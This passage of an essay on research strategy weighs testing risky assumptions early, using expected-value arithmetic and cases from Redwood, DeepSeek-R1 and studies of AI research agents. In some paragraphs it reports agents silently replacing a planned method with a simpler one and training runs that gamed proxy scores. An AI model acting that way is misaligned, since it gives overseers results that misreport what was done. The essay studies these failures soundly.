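Steinhardt's reply is a good defence of choosing a hard problem, but it doesn't excuse a team for missing a test that would have separated a good approach from a bad one. Other people's failures would have counted equally against a project that was about to succeed, whereas a classifier that had really learned to recognise injuries would have done well on the held-out rewrites. The second criticism is therefore much stronger, even though it was made in hindsight.

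Steinhardt thinks Redwood chose an interesting problem but could have realised much sooner that its methods were unlikely to work. A version of his own objection applies to this view, since it is also easy to say after a failure that the team should have noticed earlier. He had also written an essay recommending early tests, so he was likely to see their absence as the problem.

If an early test ends a project in a single afternoon, there may be nothing to publish, and nobody will know whether the idea was good. A commenter on Boris the Brave's post pointed out that his projects had got further than most failures, because each had code and a write-up, and asked to hear about ones that ended sooner. Some readers also complained that he had called useful negative results failures, so he changed the word to "minor" in a sequel, *My Minor AI Safety Research Projects (Q3 2025)*.

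Nobody ran any of these projects twice with the tests in a different order, so the cases have no control group. Redwood might still have missed its goal if it had failed its held-out check early and switched to a bigger model. But its case shows that a capable team can label hundreds of thousands of passages and publish a paper before running a check on data it already has. More cases like this would show that the mistake happens elsewhere, but not how likely a team is to make it or how much time an earlier test would save.

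## When testing first gives the wrong answer

An early test can also do harm by ending a project that would have worked. The mistake is hard to notice, because the team moves on and never finds out what it missed. The case for testing the riskiest assumption first depends on four premises:

1. A team can name its riskiest assumption in advance.
2. A quick test can show whether that assumption is true.
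3. If the test fails, the idea is probably bad.
4. Building takes a lot of time, and the team wastes most of it if the assumption is false.

None of these always holds, so it helps to know how much a wrong result costs.

### The price of a wrong result

An early test can end a project whose assumption is true (a false stop) or let a project continue when its assumption is false (a false pass). Suppose a project takes 60 days and succeeds only if one assumption is true, which has a 50% chance. A team that never tests the assumption spends 120 days per success on average, because half of its projects fail.

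Now suppose a 3-day test stops 80% of the projects whose assumption is false and 10% of those whose assumption is true. This is what happens to 100 such projects:

| | Assumption true | Assumption false |
|---|---|---|
| Test passes | 45 | 10 (false passes) |
| Test fails | 5 (false stops) | 40 |

The tests take 300 days, and the 55 projects that pass take another 3,300 days. The team gets 45 successes in 3,600 days, or one every 80 days. It loses five good projects, but it saves so much time on bad ones that it can start many more projects.

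A worse test might stop 60% of projects whether or not the assumption is true. Then 20 good projects and 20 bad ones continue, and the team gets 20 successes in 2,700 days, or one every 135 days. The team would do better with no test, but it might never notice, because most of its projects would still end early and some of the others would still succeed.

To generalise this, let B be the length of the project in days, c the length of the test, and p the chance that the assumption is true. Let s be the share of bad projects that the test stops, and f the share of good ones. The average time per success is B/p without the test, and with it

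[c + B(p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − s))] / [p(1 − f)]

The second figure is lower than the first when

c < B(1 − p)(s − f)

For the good test, the right-hand side is 60 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 21 days, so the test would be worth running even if it took almost three weeks. For the bad test, s and f are equal, so it wouldn't be worth running even if it took only an hour.

This assumes the team can always replace a lost idea with another that is just as good. If it has only one such idea, the good test saves 24 days on average but lowers the chance of success from 50% to 45%. The test is then worth running only if 5% of the value of success is less than 24 days, so success must be worth less than 480 researcher-days, or about two years of one person's work. Many ordinary papers are worth less than that, but a method that made advanced AI much safer would be worth far more. A team with a rare and important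 idea should therefore worry most about false stops.

Such a team can still test, as long as it doesn't stop after one bad result. It could run a second 3-day test whenever the first one fails, and stop only if both fail. If the two tests make mistakes independently, the team would stop only 1% of good projects and still stop 64% of bad ones. The project would take about 45 days on average instead of 36, and its chance of success would be 49.5%. For a single idea, this is better than relying on one test if success is worth more than about 200 days, and better than not testing if success is worth less than about 3,000 days. The gain is much smaller if both tests use the same small model or the same dataset, because they may then be wrong for the same reason.

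### When nobody can name the assumption

A team can't list the assumptions behind a question it hasn't thought of yet. One critic of Google DeepMind's turn towards proxy tasks argued that asking how research will have an impact can steer people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. The critic asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin, before they had their theories, trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world and considering only plans they expected to work within ten years.

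This is a good objection to testing relevance early, but a weaker one to testing whether a finding is real. Newton couldn't have known what people would do with mechanics, but he could compare his law of gravity with the motion of the Moon. Similarly, a researcher curious about how models represent time may have no idea how the work could reduce risk, but can check in an afternoon whether a pattern found in one model also appears in another.

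Newton and Darwin were also chosen as examples because they succeeded. Nobody lists the curious researchers whose work led nowhere, so the examples can't show that curiosity succeeds more often than planning. Others in the discussion replied that most progress comes from modest steps, and that curiosity also drove much of the AI research that created the risks. A field can reasonably support some people who can't say where their work is going, but a team with twelve weeks and a fixed question can usually name its main doubts.

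In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, Steinhardt also notes that researchers often want to know how interesting a problem they can solve, not just whether they can solve a particular one. He doesn't think this changes his principles much, but it does affect what a team should do after a failed test. If the deception detector catches only explicit admissions, the team could still publish a narrower paper about admissions. It should first decide whether the narrower claim would have been worth pursuing from the start, because otherwise it may drift into a project that nobody would have chosen.

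### Weak tests and bold ideas

AI agents have shown how badly quick tests can go wrong. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. One question was how a language model's personas are structured and how people can control them. The other was how to detect when new tabular data differs from the data a model expects. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and a separate compute budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

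The agents started with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the authors' own early ideas. But they tested them on small synthetic or hand-picked datasets and quickly dropped any that failed. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and spent the remaining 110 arguing that no such detector could exist, which one reviewer called "a huge leap".

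Both agents began with their most ambitious hypothesis. Kirgis and colleagues think that this order, combined with weak tests, led the agents to settle on their weakest approaches. This is plausible because a team whose two boldest ideas are both sound has a 36% chance of losing both if the test wrongly rejects 60% of sound ideas, but only a 1% chance if it wrongly rejects 10%. Testing the boldest idea first is therefore safe only if the test rarely rejects sound ideas.

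The experiment covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The agents also had to produce a paper whatever they found, which may have pushed them towards writing up negative results. Nobody knows whether the hypotheses the agents dropped were true, so these may not have been false stops, but the tests were too weak to justify dropping them. When the researchers repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw many of the same failures.

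The agents were also too slow to give up on their overall approach. They had another AI review their drafts, and it never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents usually responded by adding caveats. One agent didn't compare its method with a rival given the same amount of training until a review had rejected its draft, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. In the same few days, these agents had also abandoned ideas on too little evidence.

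### Results that expire

Next year's models may show a behaviour that today's models lack. A team that stops a project because the behaviour didn't appear should therefore record the result as "these models didn't do this in October" and save its prompts and scoring code. It can then repeat the test on each new model in about an hour, so many projects that were stopped wrongly will be delayed rather than abandoned.

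A proxy task can also stop measuring progress toward the goal while the team is working on it. For example, a lie detector's benchmark score may be a fair measure of progress at first. But after months of changes chosen to raise that score, the detector may fit the benchmark's quirks without being any better at catching lies. Google DeepMind tells researchers to keep looking for flaws in their proxy tasks and to change any that no longer track the goal. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't include a way for a team to notice when that has happened.

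One way to catch a misleading measure is to watch a second one that the team isn't trying to improve. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of how it trained a reasoning model, describes a training run in which a separate model scored the answers for helpfulness. The scores kept rising while the trained model's results on programming contest problems fell. Anyone watching only the helpfulness score would have thought training was going well.

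Reading the outputs also helps. Researchers who train models to reason often treat longer answers as a sign of more thinking. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that one small model, Mistral-7B, had begun giving long answers because they contained incoherent text in a mixture of languages.

The deception-detector team could keep its twenty scenarios without admissions as a second measure. If the benchmark score rises from 70% to 90% while the detector still catches only twelve of the twenty, the benchmark has probably stopped being useful. The team should check the second measure on a fixed schedule, such as every two weeks, because people rarely look for problems when their main score is rising. It should also write new scenarios periodically, or it will gradually choose changes that help with those twenty.

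### A method that failed on small models

DeepSeek's most important result began with a failed test. The company wanted to train models to reason using reinforcement learning alone. It would start with a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and reward correct final answers without showing it any worked solutions. It first tried this on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and measured progress on the AIME, an American maths contest for high school students. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that these models consistently failed to improve meaningfully and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer.

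DeepSeek then tried models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters, and saw large gains. After this training, the largest model scored 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, while DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, built from the same base, scored 39.2%. If the company had given up after the small models, it would have missed a method that many other groups soon adopted.

This kind of training can work on small models, although DeepSeek concludes that these ones lacked the capacity to benefit and advises researchers to test it on large models. DeepSeek trained a different 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2-Math-7B, for about 10,000 steps. It scored 22.3% on the same contest, compared with 7.9% for the version its makers had trained to follow instructions. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the work, reports that reinforcement learning has been effective on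 models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters.

The choice of test may explain part of the early failure. Zeng and colleagues applied a simple version of the method to ten base models, and all ten improved. One was DeepSeek-Math-7B, whose average over six maths tests rose from 11.3% to 29.2%. Its score on grade-school problems rose from 28.4% to 78.5%. But its score on the AIME rose only from 0% to 3.3%, or one problem out of thirty, and its final score averaged over 32 runs was 0.6%. A team that looked only at the AIME would have concluded that the training did almost nothing. DeepSeek doesn't name the 7-billion-parameter model in its failed experiments, so the choice of test may not explain that failure.

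Zeng and colleagues also found that the training fails if the practice problems are too hard for the model, and that rewarding a strict answer format holds back models that are bad at following instructions. DeepSeek's early failure could therefore have come from the size of the models, the difficulty of the contest or the details of the training, and nobody could tell which from the failed result alone.

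The AIME is also small enough to produce false passes, since ten percentage points is only three more correct answers. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) re-evaluated several small models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning. One of those groups had reported gains of 10% to 15% on the AIME and two other maths tests, but the re-evaluation found no statistically significant improvement. Of the models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting point, only one showed robust gains across the tests.

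A team can make both mistakes less likely by including problems that the model sometimes solves before training. If the model gets 30% to 60% of them right, its score has room to rise or fall, and a few hundred problems are enough to show a large change.

DeepSeek still used small-scale tests after this experience. Before its main run, which took about 101,000 GPU-hours, it tried the method on a model with about 30 billion parameters, and the promising results gave it the confidence to go ahead. The sensible scale for a first test is the smallest at which the team would expect a sound idea to work. A team that doesn't know this scale should try at least two sizes before dropping the idea.

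### What a failure counts against

Steinhardt says that a researcher whose experiment fails may have tried only 0.1% of the ways to implement a broad approach, though it is tempting to conclude "I tried X and it didn't work". He therefore asks why each attempt failed, so he can avoid others with the same flaw or find a way around it. He is also less keen than most people on publishing negative results, unless they come with an explanation of the failure.

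The 0.1% is an illustration and shouldn't be treated as the strength of the evidence. Researchers usually start with the implementation they think most likely to work, so its failure is stronger evidence against the idea than the failure of one chosen at random. Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that its idea is sound. If a sound idea would work on the first attempt 90% of the time and an unsound one never would, a failure lowers that chance to 9%. If a sound idea would work only 20% of the time, a failure lowers it only to 44%. Before running a test, the team should estimate how often a sound idea would pass. This is harder than estimating whether the idea is sound, and teams that skip it can easily read too much into a bad result.

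Sometimes the test doesn't involve the idea at all. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have AI agents take a machine learning idea from proposal to paper. In one attempt, the plan was to combine two complicated methods. When training proved slow and only 1% of the steps were complete, the agent replaced the planned method with a simpler standard one. The resulting score would have been little evidence about the original idea. On another occasion, agents went ahead with a comparison although the baseline was performing 95% below its established level. A human team in a hurry can make the same mistakes. Before accepting a failure, a team should confirm that the code does what the plan says and that the baseline reproduces its published result.

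Trehan and Chopra first gave each project a single minimal hypothesis, which is close to what advocates of early testing recommend. They found this too risky, because even a small coding error could make the agents revise the whole idea. They switched to several hypotheses for each idea, so that one could fail without ending the project. Three of the four attempts failed anyway, and they didn't measure how much the change helped.

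The successful attempt was a safety project that tried to detect jailbreaks by measuring how much a model's answers vary in meaning. The method didn't work well, but the agents' paper explained why, and an experimental conference for AI-written research accepted it. Steinhardt thinks this sort of negative result is worth publishing.

### Many quick attempts

The commenter on Perez's tips who doubted Steinhardt's approach recommends many quick attempts instead, in the hope that one yields an insight that generalises. This is similar to early testing, because a quick attempt is itself a test that takes little work. The disagreement is about whether, after a failure, the team should try the idea again in another form or move to a new one. The better choice depends on what else the team could be working on.

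Suppose a sound idea works in 20% of attempts and an unsound one never works. The team has one promising idea with a 50% chance of being sound, and a long list of others with a 10% chance each. A first attempt at one of the others has a 2% chance of working. After nine failures, another attempt at the promising idea has a 2.4% chance, and after ten it has a 1.9% chance. So the team should try its best idea up to ten times before moving on. But if it had a second, equally promising idea, it should switch after one failure, because a fresh attempt would have a 10% chance and a repeat would have only 8.9%. This calculation assumes that all attempts take the same time. If the team can reuse its code for a repeat, it should persist longer.

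Some evidence on this choice comes from another field. Zhuo, in *Navigating the Exploitation-Exploration Tradeoff*, studied American laboratories that worked out the structures of proteins between 2000 and 2015. The laboratories ran nearly a million trials on more than 300,000 projects, and about 98% failed. Their choices resembled a rule that favours projects with good results so far but adds a bonus for those tried less often.

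Zhuo simulated what would have happened under other rules. A greedy rule, which always picks the project that currently looks best, consistently did worse. For one major laboratory, exploring for a while and then committing to the best options could have raised its total rewards by up to 28%. Some other laboratories were already using the best rule tested. These are simulations, and a protein trial has a much clearer outcome than a test of a research idea. But the greedy rule's poor results give teams a reason to return occasionally to an idea that failed once, because otherwise they won't learn whether the failure was bad luck.

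### When building takes days

Early testing is most valuable when it prevents a lot of building, and coding agents have made building quicker. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did all the engineering for both projects. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the study, eleven colleagues answered a question about failures, and nine of them expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

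The earlier example shows how this affects the value of a test. The table below keeps the same 3-day test and shortens the project.

| Length of project | Days per success without the test | Days per success with the test | For a single idea, the test pays if success is worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 120 | 80 | 480 days |
| 30 days | 60 | 43 | 210 days |
| 20 days | 40 | 31 | 120 days |
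| 12 days | 24 | 21 | 48 days |
| 6 days | 12 | 14 | Never pays |

For a team with plenty of ideas, the test is worth running as long as the project takes at least about nine days. Below that, the team may as well build the whole thing. For a single idea, the limit falls faster as projects get shorter, because a correct stop saves less while a false stop loses just as much. The last column exaggerates this somewhat, because success is also worth fewer days once the team can do more with each day.

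Nobody knows which row describes safety research today. In June 2025 Braun, an interpretability researcher, estimated in *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* that six to twelve months of better tools could make his work three to five times as fast as it had been a year earlier. A 60-day project would then take 12 to 20 days. Two months later, after his team had moved from toy models to real ones, he lowered the estimate for the team's current work to 1.5 to 2 times, or 30 to 40 days for the same project. These are one person's forecasts, and agents have improved since then.

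The 3-day test might get faster as well. If the project and the test both became three times as fast, the team should make the same decision as before. But many good tests consist of reading and interpreting transcripts, which agents may speed up less than coding.

Reusable tools weaken the case for testing first in a similar way. If half of a 60-day project produces tools that the team will use again even if the project fails, a failure wastes only 30 days, and the team should use the 30-day row. But the two objections partly offset each other, because keeping a tool that an agent could rebuild in an afternoon saves only an afternoon.

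#### Judgement or computing power

When coding is faster, the main constraints are researchers' judgement and computing power, and which matters more depends on the project. In the two main runs by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents left more than half of their $3,000 for model usage unspent. The reviewers objected mostly to the choice of data and experiments, and Kirgis and colleagues think more time would have produced longer papers with the same faults. The GPT-5.6 Sol run used up its $3,000 in just over two days, but it spent most of the money moving between hypotheses and had little left when it began to test its best one properly. More money might have helped, but so would better decisions about where to spend it.

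On a small project, a false pass mostly wastes the time people spend supervising the work and interpreting the results. *DeepSeek-R1* assumes a price of $2 an hour for a powerful GPU. At that price, running one continuously for 60 days would cost $2,880, much less than two months of a researcher's pay. DeepSeek's main run would cost about $202,000. A false pass before a run like that wastes a great deal of computing, so a careful test of several days is easy to justify.

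A small team can therefore have an agent start on the pipeline while its members read transcripts and check the labels. If the labels are bad, the team has wasted some compute and any time it spent checking the agent's code. The team should still agree on its stopping criterion before the agent starts.
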